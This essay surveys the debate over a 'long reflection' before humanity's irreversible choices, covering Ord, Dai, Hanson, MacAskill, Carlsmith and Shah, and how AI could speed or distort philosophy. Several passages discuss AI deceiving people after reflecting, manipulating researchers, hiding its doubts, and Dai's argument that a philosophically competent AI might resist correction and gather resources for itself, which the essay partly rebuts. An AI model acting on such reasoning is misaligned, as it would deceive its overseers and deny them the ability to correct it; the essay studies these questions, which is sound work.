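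By Ord's figures, a million years of reflection would make up for the galaxies lost to the delay if it improved what civilisation did in each remaining galaxy by one part in 5,000. Slower spacecraft could reach fewer galaxies, but the proportion lost by waiting is roughly the same at any speed above about 2 percent of the speed of light. After a billion years, the loss would reach about 20 percent. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, which Ord does not regard as settled. If the universe's expansion is not accelerating, these limits might not apply.

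The loss of galaxies during a long pause is minor compared with the risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 1 percent per century, a 10,000-year pause carries a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, which is about 300,000 times the share of galaxies lost. The calculation also leaves out what people alive now would lose from a delay, and many of them care much more about their own lives than about distant galaxies.

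### Dai's Long Self-Correction

Dai thinks the word "reflection" is misleading because it suggests that people have only lacked time to think. They might then expect to finish by thinking for longer, or by having aligned AI think for them. In his 2026 post he proposes a Long Self-Correction instead. He argues that humans are too flawed to build or oversee powerful AI safely, or to serve as the source of its values. He lists eight flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with AI assistance or greater intelligence.

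Several of them concern competence. All the main moral theories have serious problems, and people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't understand philosophy well enough to know how to get better at it. They also overrate themselves. Dai's examples include the early years of Yudkowsky's institute and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder said he wanted to do as much good as possible. Dai thinks both organisations tried to maximise their impact while taking their philosophical and strategic ability for granted.

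People's motives are also flawed. Much of what they want is power and status, which one person can usually gain only at someone else's expense. Dai sees status games behind human morality, and these games often penalise careful thought. People are also easy to manipulate through flattery, hero worship and philosophical arguments that merely sound plausible. Because they don't see how these problems connect, they put too much faith in partial solutions, such as corrigible AI or making sure the right people win the AI race.

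One commenter replied that FTX looked like fraud combined with bad incentives, which made it weak evidence about philosophical overconfidence. The commenter also thought that the desire for status might be worth keeping, since it motivates most people to do anything, and that the real bottleneck was large-scale coordination, which Dai mentions only in passing. The point about FTX is fair, but Dai's charge of overconfidence doesn't depend on that case alone. Philosophers and political movements have often held incompatible views with great confidence, and they cannot all have been right.

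Ord agreed with so much of the post that he regarded the two proposals as parts of the same thing, though he was unsure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful statement. This surprised Dai, because *The Precipice* had sounded much more optimistic. Both now base their hopes on past moral progress, which Dai calls mysterious, and want to protect the conditions that allowed it.

Ord and Dai still disagree about whether safety or reflection should come first. Ord would deal with the current dangers and build good protections against future ones before the reflection begins. Dai believes humanity can secure itself only after it has mostly corrected its flaws. Even if people removed every other danger, they could drift towards a wrong answer during the reflection and never recover, or end it too early out of collective overconfidence. Either mistake could permanently destroy humanity's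 potential, which Ord himself defines as an existential catastrophe.

Ord replies that he expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He concedes that "first eliminate all traps, then reflect" is a simplification. But slow traps can be hard to see. A society that gradually came to admire flattery would also gradually lose the people most likely to object. Dai's order is also difficult, because people would have to survive nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and resist the temptation to build superintelligence, during a correction that might take thousands of years. Another commenter asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe, and Dai's post doesn't provide a test.

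Another commenter suggested the less demanding goal of preventing the few changes that nobody can undo, which is close to Ord's short list of radical technologies and choices. The commenter reasoned that people learn by trial and error, so they should correct themselves by default as long as their errors remain small enough to survive and slow enough to fix.

### Whether a pause needs a world government

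The economist Robin Hanson, who writes about long-run social change, called the proposal "spectacularly bad" in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). Stefan Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021) reproduces the core of his argument. Hanson argues that irreversible change usually comes from many small local choices that push in the same direction. Within a few decades, these add up to changes that would be enormously difficult to reverse, even if reversal is possible in principle. Governments have to stop a few exceptional events to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic, but to keep ordinary social change from accumulating for centuries, they would need to coordinate so strongly and intrusively that Hanson thinks the result would deserve the name "world government".

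He also doubts that the pause would end. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values might come to see it as proper, or even ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and the pause could continue forever.

Ord replies that critics such as Hanson attack a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology and choices. One commenter on Schubert's post similarly suggested allowing changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as reversal remains possible in principle and the search for truth continues to guide society's long-term direction. Another participant objected that almost nothing short of extinction counts as irreversible if people are willing to sacrifice enough to reverse it.

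The narrower version avoids much of Hanson's first objection, since an agreement not to build superintelligence requires far less control than an agreement to keep society unchanged. But it gives up some of what the reflection promised, because over 5,000 years ordinary changes in family life, religion and political loyalty could alter people's values beyond recognition, even if nobody adopts a radical technology. The people who finish the reflection might no longer care about the questions that prompted it, and governments that tried to prevent those changes would need the kind of control that Hanson fears.

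Some commenters thought Hanson underestimated how comfortable people are with stability. Before the Industrial Revolution most societies changed slowly, and many political movements still aim to slow or reverse change. This makes a long pause easier to imagine, but it also strengthens his second objection, because people who like stability may never vote to end the pause. Others considered even a permanent reflection better than extinction, or than a future in which economic competition strips away most of what people value. But one participant preferred an unregulated society of computer-emulated minds to a permanent reflection.

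### Reaching the pause and keeping it going

Critics such as Felix Stocker doubt that people could become safe without first making irreversible choices. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), his example is nuclear war, because people understand the technology well and the danger comes mostly from politics. Eliminating the risk might require a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Human enhancement raises the same difficulty. MacAskill suggested that some of the people doing the reflecting might already have augmented minds, and if the enhancement changed what they valued, they might already have ruled out the best future.

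This is a serious objection to a strict sequence in which people first become safe and only then make important choices, but it is weaker against Ord's looser version. Some safety measures are much easier to undo than others. Governments can withdraw from an arms treaty or close a disease-monitoring agency, but they could hardly undo inherited genetic changes across a whole population. People could use the reversible measures first and leave the rest until they understood more. They would still have to decide which measures are reversible, and a world government that began with an exit clause might later have the power to remove it.

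Stocker also doubts that the pause would last. A 10,000-year reflection would require about 500 generations to give up some of their own interests for very distant descendants. The first group to settle the galaxy might expect such a large reward that breaking the agreement would be selfishly rational. As others came to expect a breach, they would see less point in waiting and more reason to go first. Stocker concludes that everyone would know the reflection had no chance of being completed unless authoritarian institutions prevented people from acting on their interests.

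An estimate of zero is too strong, because people can value an agreement for its own sake and governments can punish violations without controlling everything. But the length of the pause makes even a small annual risk serious. If the agreement has a 0.1 percent chance of being broken each year, it has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000. A 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years would require an annual risk of no more than about one in 95,000.

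Stocker thinks the best reply is a much shorter reflection, in which powerful computers find the answers in days. He isn't satisfied with it, because people could still make irreversible mistakes while building the computers.

In an earlier argument that MichaelA also quotes, Lukas Gloor addresses people who would focus on survival now and leave moral philosophy to their descendants. He argues that if careful and compassionate people end up in control of the future, they will already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. He expects most suffering to come from futures in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. The prospect of a long reflection is therefore a weak reason to postpone work on preventing those futures.

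### Thinking cut off from practice

A pause could also make people worse at the thinking it was supposed to improve. In war and commerce, groups suffer for misunderstanding the world, as when an army loses a battle because it misjudged its supply lines or a company loses money because it misjudged its customers. Engineers succeed by reasoning carefully and noticing when an argument fails, and they can bring the same habits to moral questions. In a society with little competition or growth, ideas could spread mainly because they are enjoyable or because believing them earns approval. If growth stopped, people could gain mostly at one another's expense, which would give them a strong incentive to argue that they morally deserve a larger share.

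As a partial safeguard, MacAskill has proposed that different societies try different ways of living, with fairly free migration to show which ones people prefer. This evidence is useful but can mislead. A society that has few children and relies on its neighbours to raise the next generation might attract many migrants even though it could not survive alone.

One commenter on Dai's post challenged Ord and Dai's assumption that moral progress will continue if people protect the conditions for it. The commenter attributed much of past progress to technology. In this view, machines made slavery less useful to the rich, prosperity gave people more time to consider moral questions, and video made cruelty by public figures harder to hide. The commenter pointed to the treatment of farm animals as a sign that people's motives have changed much less than their circumstances. If that is right, restricting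 technology could also slow moral progress.

Ord's version avoids much of this problem at first, because most research, trade and competition would continue, but the problem becomes harder to avoid later. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord puts humanity's current power use at about 12 trillion watts and the Sun's output at about 4×10²⁶ watts. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in under 1,600 years. People who had not yet settled other stars would then have to stop increasing their energy use, so a 10,000-year reflection would include more than 8,000 years without that kind of growth. They could still compete and invent things in other ways, or decide that limited settlement was safe enough to begin.

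Stocker points out that Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it. If people had reached the reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, their philosophers might be just as reluctant to conclude that those systems had mattered. Stocker also doubts that there is a single answer to find, because Athens and Sparta each achieved goods that the other had to give up. MacAskill's idea of dividing the universe would let people pursue both kinds of good in different places, if they could agree on the division.

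## Building safe AI first and leaving philosophy for later

A society that expects to become wiser can postpone some of its hardest questions until then. In a part of *Superintelligence* headed "Philosophy with a deadline", Bostrom turned this idea into a rule for choosing research. He argues that a discovery makes information available sooner, so its value is what people gain from having the answer early, which can be very little even when the answer is extremely important. A participant in *Superintelligence 29* repeats a joke Bostrom took from a colleague, that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that its winner could have done something important and didn't. If someone else would have proved the theorem five years later and nobody used it in the meantime, the world gained almost nothing from the earlier proof.

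### What an earlier answer is worth

Suppose a philosopher in 2027 can spend ten years on one of two questions and would succeed at either. One is which welfare threshold, if any, is correct in population ethics. The other is how to tell whether an AI system will really accept shutdown. Each answer informs a single decision and has no value if it comes after that decision.

| | Population threshold | AI shutdown |
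|---|---|---|
| Answer arrives if the philosopher works on it | 2037 | 2037 |
| Answer arrives otherwise | 2060 | 2045 |
| Date of the decision | 2100 | 2040 |
| Value of having the answer by then | 1,000 | 100 |
| Value of the philosopher's work | 0 | 100 |

The population answer is worth ten times as much as the shutdown answer to the people who use it. Without the philosopher, though, successors would still find the population answer forty years before anyone needed it, while the shutdown answer would come five years late. The table understates the case for safety work, because a world that loses control of its AI will have no successors to answer anything. Bostrom wants talented people to postpone some of the eternal questions for a while and make it more likely that competent successors will exist.

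The result depends heavily on when people make irreversible choices about settling space. If they make them in 2050, the population work is worth 1,000 and the philosopher should do that instead. Even a 10 percent chance of such an early choice makes the two projects equally valuable. MacAskill's account of gradual lock-in suggests that these choices could come early and without much warning.

The example also assumes that the philosopher is equally good at both jobs. Someone who has spent twenty years on ethics may contribute little to safety engineering, and one member of the reading group thought that engineers would be more useful than mathematicians if time were short. Another rejected Bostrom's priorities, arguing that the hardest questions in his book are philosophical ones about what "value" means. However, Bostrom gives high priority to finding "crucial considerations", ideas that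 could reverse people's view of which actions help, and philosophers may be well suited to finding them.

### Which philosophy AI developers need

Applying Bostrom's rule requires identifying which philosophical questions come up early. Joe Carlsmith does much of this in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He is a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, but the essay gives only his own views.

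Carlsmith starts from a common task in philosophy, working out how a familiar concept applies to an unfamiliar case. A philosopher might define knowledge as justified true belief, then imagine a man who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. His belief is true and justified, but most people would deny that he knows the time, so either the definition or the judgement must be revised. Like Dai, Carlsmith compares this to what a machine-learning system must do when it receives inputs unlike its training data. For example, an AI trained to be honest in ordinary conversations may later have to apply the idea of honesty when it has far more knowledge and skill than the people it learned from.

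There may be no objectively correct way to extend values to new cases. Carlsmith's example is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. Even people with the same values could extend them to pigs in different ways, and they might care a great deal that an AI reasons as they do without being able to say how they reason. He therefore wants AI to do "human-like" philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, and leaves open which humans should set the standard.

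All this makes philosophy part of alignment, but Carlsmith thinks people can easily conclude too much from it. He accepts most of Dai's first premise, agreeing that a good future probably requires right answers about consciousness, moral status, decision theory and metaethics. But he denies that people need those answers, or a proven method for finding them, before building powerful AI. In his view, people must handle the choices immediately ahead of them, and can do so without knowing how the whole future will go. He thinks some alignment researchers have set themselves the much larger task of guaranteeing that whole future through a single act, such as installing a perfect dictator.

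An AI that follows instructions can also have imperfect values. Yudkowsky has argued that people could not build even a machine that maximises paperclips, because it would search for odd objects that met its own definition of a paperclip but not theirs. Telling it to ask people first would only move the problem to odd cases of "asking". Carlsmith replies that a concept has to withstand only the pressure that a particular system puts on it. An AI that tries to be honest while booking flights is not searching the universe for the most extreme instance of honesty. It could have a slightly alien concept, which he calls "schmonesty", and still be honest whenever it matters, much as two people with different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy. He admits that restrictions cause their own problems, since a system may respond to a ban by choosing the nearest thing the ban doesn't cover.

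Carlsmith's case is strongest for behaviour that could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe. Nobody needs a theory of value to see that an AI should not kill everyone, copy itself out of its developer's control or lie about its motives. Subtler questions mostly come up in ordinary tasks, where an error usually does less harm and a well-behaved AI can often ask someone. But people can recognise misconduct without being able to prevent it. Carlsmith notes that an AI committed to honesty might reflect further, decide that honesty was misguided and begin to deceive people. If developers caught the deception, they would know that something had gone wrong, but they would still need to influence how the AI reflects.

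### Mistakes that last

People constantly get philosophical questions wrong and carry on. Carlsmith's examples range from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person. He adds that less clear cases often matter less. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the features that make them doubt it may also make them value it less.

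That reasoning applies better to the pattern than to sentient AI. An AI system could have experiences as intense as a person's and still seem like a borderline case, only because biologists have never seen anything like it.

Carlsmith counts a philosophical mistake as existentially harmful only if it sends civilisation down a wrong path more or less permanently. Early decisions about space settlement and global governance could do this if they become locked in or go uncorrected for long enough. AI systems that approach decision theory badly while negotiating or fighting with one another could do it too. AI might also systematically manipulate people, and philosophers still have only a poor account of where persuasion becomes manipulation.

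For most of these, he proposes that developers first build AIs that don't go rogue and use them for jobs where somewhat alien ways of thinking are acceptable. These include experiments on alignment and, more controversially, drafting the arguments that a new system is safe to deploy. Developers would then use those AIs to prepare for the questions that require a closer match to human thought, perhaps by building more human-like systems, emulating human brains on computers, or finding ways to rely on ordinary human judgement.

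Manipulation is an exception to this order, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because the first AI research assistants would already be able to manipulate the researchers. Under Bostrom's rule, the philosophy of manipulation is therefore urgent, though population ethics may not be. This is a large exception because every later step relies on people judging well what their AIs tell them.

### Could people and AI work it out together?

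Carlsmith's plan assumes that AI with imperfect philosophy could help people do the remaining philosophical work. Shah defended a similar idea against Dai in 2019, in the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Shah had planned to tell his newsletter's readers that corrigible AI would probably "just work", as long as enough of its overseers cared about getting the questions right.

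Dai asked how this would prevent AI from corrupting people's values, whether on purpose or by accident. Shah thought deliberate corruption was mainly a problem of incentives, which policy could address. To prevent accidental corruption, he thought cautious overseers could tell the AI that they were worried about their values changing, and it would take care. When Dai objected that the AI's own questions could change those values, Shah suggested that it hold back the risky ones while it helped people develop a theory of value corruption. He also pointed out that a person might think of the same questions without AI. But the AI would need some idea of which questions were risky before it had the theory.

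Shah proposed that the overseers and the AI solve metaphilosophy together, but Dai doubted that AI could help much unless people had made progress first. Shah thought this could mean that metaphilosophy is too hard for AI, but that would be true whether or not people worked on it now, so it gave them no reason to start. It could also mean that AI would be unable to help because people had neglected the subject, but Shah saw no argument for that. At most, the AI might infer from the neglect that people didn't care, and they could tell it that they did.

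Early philosophical work might make people better at recognising good philosophy when an AI produces it, even if it did not make AI any better at philosophy. Shah's dilemma leaves out this benefit, and Dai's worry that nobody would notice AI leading them astray is a reason to value that benefit.

### Whether AI widens the gap

Much of the disagreement was about speed. Dai expected AI to accelerate technology more than philosophy. Shah had once agreed, but now thought he had confused this with the claim that technology would outpace philosophy in a world with AI. He thought technology may well do so, as it already does, but that decisions about AI should depend on whether the gap would grow faster with AI than without it.

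If AI speeds up technology and philosophy equally, the gap between them grows faster but their ratio stays the same. Suppose technology advances by ten units per decade and philosophy by one, so the gap grows by nine. If AI makes both ten times as fast, they advance by 100 and ten, and the gap grows by 90 per decade. People still get one unit of philosophy for every ten of technology. The speedup makes matters worse if courts, voters and legislatures need calendar time to absorb new ideas, but it changes nothing if all that matters is how much philosophy people have done before each new invention.

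Shah gave several reasons why AI might not favour technology over philosophy. Humans are only just capable of philosophy and other animals can't do it, whereas some animals manage a little technology, so philosophy might have more room to improve. Philosophers have also put a lot of writing online for models to learn from, while new technology often requires real-world experiments that produce little data. Finally, he expected developers to create AI in roughly the way evolution created people, which would give it a similar mix of abilities.

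Dai guessed that scientists and engineers had written at least ten times as much as philosophers. He put more weight on experiments, because even a few can reveal that a technical project has gone wrong, so developers can push AI much harder in technical work. Without such checks in philosophy, people would have to choose between letting the gap between technical and philosophical progress grow faster and accepting the added risk of using machine learning to speed up philosophy.

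By the end, Dai conceded that AI might acquire philosophical ability by luck, and that things could then turn out well even if nobody solved metaphilosophy first. Shah agreed that experiments gave technology an advantage over philosophy wherever developers trained AI directly on the work, although he expected they would need indirect methods that built on human reasoning. He also called the danger of relying on luck a strong argument for Dai's position. He remained optimistic, but removed that opinion from the newsletter because he had no good argument for it. One reason he gave was that, over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world faster than technology had led people astray. But he saw a flaw in this reasoning, since people who had inherited corrupted values would not see them as corrupt.

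In 2026, Tillman observed that AI gains come most easily in fields like mathematics and hacking, which fits Dai's point about experiments better. This supports the prediction that technical ability would quickly get ahead, but it doesn't settle Shah's narrower question, because philosophy could still be advancing faster with AI than it would have without it.

### Safety work that brings deployment forward

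Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, published in November 2025, challenges the idea of solving safety first. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI until it is solved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked, so leaders may deploy anyway. Dai argues that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm, because solving them brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. He came to this idea while wondering why he felt bad that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, when he had long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment.

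Suppose a legible problem will take eight years to solve and an illegible one will take seven. Companies deploy as soon as no legible problem remains, so they deploy in year eight, with both solved. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in five years, companies deploy while the illegible one is still two years from a solution. If someone has made the illegible problem legible by then, companies wait until year seven. Dai concludes that making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

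Several commenters doubted that leaders would delay deployment until legible problems are solved. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If companies in the example would deploy in year five regardless, solving the legible problem by then only helps. Dai replied that his argument could apply to whichever problems do delay deployment. That keeps the argument sound, but it may then cover few problems, because the clearest examples he gave were AI that openly wants human extinction or helps terrorists on demand.

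Another commenter argued that researchers do their best safety work once a danger is visible, because they can then run experiments on it. On this view, Carlsmith's work at Anthropic would improve the document that describes how its models should behave, without making dangerous AI arrive sooner. Dai also reconstructs a reply from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that people may have to solve some legible problems to gain the skills for less legible ones. His argument was about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A commenter used the same technique as the main example of progress on legible problems that makes illegible ones worse. Whether safety work does harm therefore depends heavily on the particular work, and Dai's argument is more a reason to check each case than to stop.

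Dai has since moved further from the idea of building first. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says at least one serious AI risk other than takeover will likely remain unacceptably high without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. One of his examples is the welfare of AI systems, and protecting it may depend on a good understanding of consciousness. In Bostrom's terms, that question has an early deadline, because companies may create such systems long before wiser successors can tell what the systems feel.

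### Problems that obedient AI might not solve

One commenter on the 2025 post asked Dai which philosophical problems could not wait for a corrigible AI. Dai pointed to a draft, *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*. In it, he grants that people might reasonably hope AI will help with more technical questions, such as decision theory. He also concedes that an AI may not need a solution to metaethics or metaphilosophy if its user knows that their values are uncertain and wants to examine them carefully. The AI can keep the user safe, gather resources for them and let them think.

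Dai believes that most people are not like this. He describes how devotion to parents in China became steadily more extreme, until people held up as a moral example someone who had cut off some of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent. This would have felt like moral progress to those involved. If a person's values can change this much through ordinary social life, and they have no interest in examining them, it is unclear what an AI would have to do to help them. Dai thinks that giving such people godlike powers could be as catastrophic as an AI takeover. This is a problem for Carlsmith because he wants AI to strengthen the processes by which civilisation improves itself, and those processes include the status contests that Dai fears.

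The commenter still thought corrigible AI was the better option, and suggested institutions to protect the philosophical work. Everyone would first get a high standard of living. A worldwide search would then find the most able philosophers, using a test checked against independent assessments, and give them somewhere to work away from public pressure. To keep them honest, they could work in twenty groups, with one group chosen at random at the end and a thirty-year delay before anyone acted on its conclusions. Another participant warned that the plan could be corrupted and would probably be unpopular, and that whatever body controlled a corrigible AI would also need aligning. The random choice would reduce the reward for capturing any single group, but someone would still have to write the test used to select the philosophers.

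### Whether a good philosopher would obey

Dai has also come to doubt that an AI could be both reliably obedient and good at philosophy. Nobody has settled metaethics, so a competent philosopher should be unsure what values are. An AI that was unsure would have to take moral realism seriously, and if there are moral facts, it might be obliged to follow them even when its users wanted something else. A careful person with such doubts might gather resources, avoid moral disasters and wait to understand more, and Dai thinks a careful AI would have the same reason to do this on its own behalf. A corrigible AI would also often have to accept correction from people it could see were wrong about very important matters.

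Training might conceal the conflict. An AI rewarded for loyalty could become a confident moral anti-realist, since that view leaves it the least reason to doubt that obedience is right. It could also profess uncertainty but never apply it to its own values, or hide its doubts. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad suggest testing alignment methods on evolutionary debunking arguments, which might have such effects. These arguments hold that natural selection shaped people's moral beliefs to help them survive, whether or not the beliefs were true, so people have less reason to trust them. An AI that found this convincing might revise human values drastically. Dale and Saad conclude that an alignment method that can't handle these arguments is not a complete solution.

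But doubt alone gives an AI no reason to disobey. A doctor can be unsure that patients' choices matter more than their health and still refuse to operate without consent. An AI that is uncertain about values also has reason to distrust its own conclusions, and accepting correction keeps other options open. Dai's argument therefore counts mainly against complete certainty that obedience is right, and Carlsmith's plan does not require that certainty. The argument is harder to answer when an AI has become confident that its overseers are mistaken.

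One reply to Dai was to divide the work among different AI systems. Some would do philosophy without any sense of themselves as agents, others would plan on behalf of people or institutions, and others would be simple tools that follow instructions. The person who suggested this was unsure whether the conflict would return in the arrangement as a whole. A philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety similarly hoped for assistants with no philosophical views that they want to act on. Such an assistant could set out every position on a question, the objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers can spend a whole career on a small part of this work.

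Dai answered that the map of arguments grows exponentially. If every argument drew three replies, the tenth round would contain 59,049 replies, and someone would have to judge which were worth pursuing. Philosophers who have read the same literature already reach different conclusions. If technology is also raising urgent questions faster than people can read the arguments, Dai expects many people to let the AI decide.

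## Letting AI do centuries of philosophy in years

If AI can produce arguments much faster than people can read them, it might also let humanity complete a long reflection in much less time. A shorter reflection would leave less time for a war or a broken agreement to interrupt it. In *For A Deep Reflection*, Matthew Adelstein suggests that people working with AI might make more progress in a few years than people alone could make in 1,000. Arel (2025) used the term "deep reflection" slightly earlier, in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, for a comprehensive study of the considerations that matter most in planning for the best achievable future.

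Adelstein points out that a civilisation that settled the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with it, and one that left sixty years ago might have taken racial segregation. He doesn't think the case for reflection requires moral realism, since a person can deny that beauty is objective and still see that making the universe beautiful would take careful thought. He argues that anyone who doubts that reflection improves decisions at all should want people to reflect less than they do now, because the current amount is unlikely to be exactly right. This argument is incomplete, because someone can believe that a year of careful thought helps and still doubt that a thousand years' worth, done mostly by machines, would help much more. The proposal depends on how fast AI's intellectual work can grow and how much of the reflection AI can do.

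### How fast AI's intellectual work could grow

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth of AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. They estimate that running a model of a given ability becomes roughly ten times cheaper each year as developers find more efficient methods. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens, the word fragments that models process, and by early 2025 a better model cost about four cents for the same amount. Companies also add enough computing hardware to increase their capacity for running models about 2.5 times each year. Together, the two trends would let them run 25 times as many copies of the same model every year.

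The number of human researchers grows by no more than 4 percent a year. AI research effort is growing 25-fold a year, or by 2,400 percent, which is at least 600 times as fast. This difference in growth matters little while AI does a small share of the world's research, but enormously once AI contributes as much as humans do. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to reach that point within two decades, and possibly well within one.

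In their conservative scenario, AI reaches that point just as a shortage of electricity stops training runs from getting any larger. Research on AI doesn't set off a cycle of faster and faster improvement, and the other trends slow by about 30 percent. The research effort contributed by AI would still grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They estimate this would produce more than 300 years' worth of technological progress in those ten years.

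Their model includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, and people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Because of the duplication, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume 100 times as much effort speeds up research only about 30 times. By the same rule, speeding it up 1,000 times would take 10,000 times the effort. The table shows how soon effort would grow that much at different rates, including a much slower one Adelstein uses as an illustration in *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*.

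| Growth in research effort | Increase over ten years | Time to reach 10,000 times the starting effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent a year (human researchers) | 1.5 times | 235 years |
| 3 times a year (Adelstein's illustration) | 59,000 times | 8.4 years |
| 5 times a year (conservative scenario) | 10 million times | 5.7 years |
| 25 times a year (trends in early 2025) | 95 trillion times | 2.9 years |

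Given these figures, the quantity of thinking is unlikely to be the main obstacle. They are weaker evidence about philosophy in particular, because the rule about duplication comes from studies of productivity in the whole economy. If philosophical arguments have to build on one another in sequence, extra thinkers will add less than they do in engineering. A million copies of one model might also duplicate one another's work more than a million people with different educations would. But MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that about half of what looks like duplication among humans occurs because the ablest people tend to become researchers first. Those who join later are less productive on average, which would not be true of additional copies of an AI system.

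### Whether philosophy would speed up more than science

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring the fastest progress in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. They expect slower progress in particle physics and drug development, where researchers have to wait for experiments. Most philosophy needs no laboratory, so it may belong with the faster fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse also quote Bostrom's speculation that people have made such slow progress on philosophy's "eternal problems" because the human brain is poorly suited to them. He compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, a machine built for philosophy could have much room to improve on them.

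Dai argued in 2019 that AI would probably speed up technology more than philosophy. In a later exchange with MacAskill on the EA Forum, he considered the reverse plausible, because waiting for experimental results could slow science and technology but apparently not philosophy and strategic thinking. He was not sure what this implied.

The two remarks are compatible, because AI could produce philosophical arguments faster than scientific results but be much worse at judging which arguments are good. James Tillman's essay for Forethought suggests that this would also limit the speedup. A model gains little from redrafting an argument if it can't tell whether each draft is better than the last. Tillman expects extra computation to become useful in more fields as models get better at recognising small differences in quality.

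### The part that runs at human speed

Suppose people working alone would need T₀ years to finish reflecting. A fraction f of the work must still happen at human speed, and AI does the rest s times as fast. If one part follows the other, the total time is

T = T₀ × (f + (1 − f)/s)

Computer engineers use the same relation, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. Suppose the reflection would take people 1,000 years and AI works 1,000 times as fast as they do. If 5 percent of the work stays at human speed, people need 50 years for their part and AI needs slightly under one year for the rest, about 51 years in all. If only 0.1 percent stays at human speed, each part takes about a year, and the whole reflection takes about two.

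| Share at human speed | AI 10 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | AI 1,000,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 101 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 1% | 109 years | 11 years | 10 years |
| 5% | 145 years | 51 years | 50 years |
| 20% | 280 years | 201 years | 200 years |

Once AI is fast, the work people do takes up almost all the remaining time. If people do 5 percent of the work, replacing AI that is 1,000 times as fast as people with AI that is a million times as fast saves less than a year. Reducing the human share to 1 percent saves 40 years. People and AI could save a little more by working at the same time, but the total can't fall below the time people need for their part.

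Institutions take up some of that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency had to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and even superintelligence might not shorten that much. Decision-makers also need time to learn enough to judge the advice they receive. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different course "filled with far more risks".

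Testing ideas in practice may take much longer. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* thought that moral reasoning, like any other reasoning, needs regular checks against the world, and preferred that humanity reflect while expanding into space. To learn whether a society can live well under an unfamiliar moral code, people may have to watch several generations grow up under it. Four generations of 25 years would take 10 percent of a 1,000-year reflection. The human share of the work would also include changes in a person's own values if, as some philosophers think, nobody can make those changes for someone else.

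Reading also takes time. If 10,000 philosophers each wrote one paper a year for 1,000 years, they would produce ten million papers. Someone who read one a day for ten years would finish 3,650, or about one in 2,700. AI would have to choose which papers people read and summarise the rest, which would give it a large influence over the conclusion even if people made the final decision. But AI could also reduce the human share of the work by explaining difficult arguments and answering each reader's objections. That share depends partly on the subject and partly on how much people insist on doing themselves.

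### Letting people decide how long to reflect

Nobody has to settle that question in advance. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, written for Forethought, MacAskill imagines the country leading in AI pausing development for one month, which it could plausibly do alone without losing its lead. After that, its leaders might decide they needed another month, and then several more. Alternatively, once aligned human-level AI existed, the leading country could invite every other country to a constitutional convention. Delegates would have a month to decide questions such as who owns resources in space and what rights AI systems have. If they needed longer, they could adopt a one-year constitution and then negotiate again.

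MacAskill thinks the process might take thousands of years if people want to do all the reflection themselves, but might take only months if they are willing to defer to AI advisers. A month is less than 0.01 percent of 1,000 years. To finish a 1,000-year reflection in a month, people could do only that fraction of the work at their own speed, which is close to accepting the AI's conclusions as they come.

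One reader of Forethought's essay noticed that a series of constitutions lasting a month, then a year, then longer looks a lot like the gradual lock-in that MacAskill warns about. The same reader doubted that extending reflection is comparable to entrenching power, because rulers who entrench themselves want the same thing throughout, while people's motives can change as they reflect. That makes it less clear why a little reflection should lead to more. Another reader expected supporters of rapid AI development to see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one. They would have some reason to, since MacAskill's essay recommends the short pause partly because it could lead to a longer one.

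MacAskill and Dai disagree about how much a short pause would achieve. In their exchange on the EA Forum, MacAskill argued that the value of extra time grows at most logarithmically, so each doubling of the time adds no more value than the one before. Going from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as going from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to arrange. He thought the early months would be especially valuable because they would keep people from being taken by surprise.

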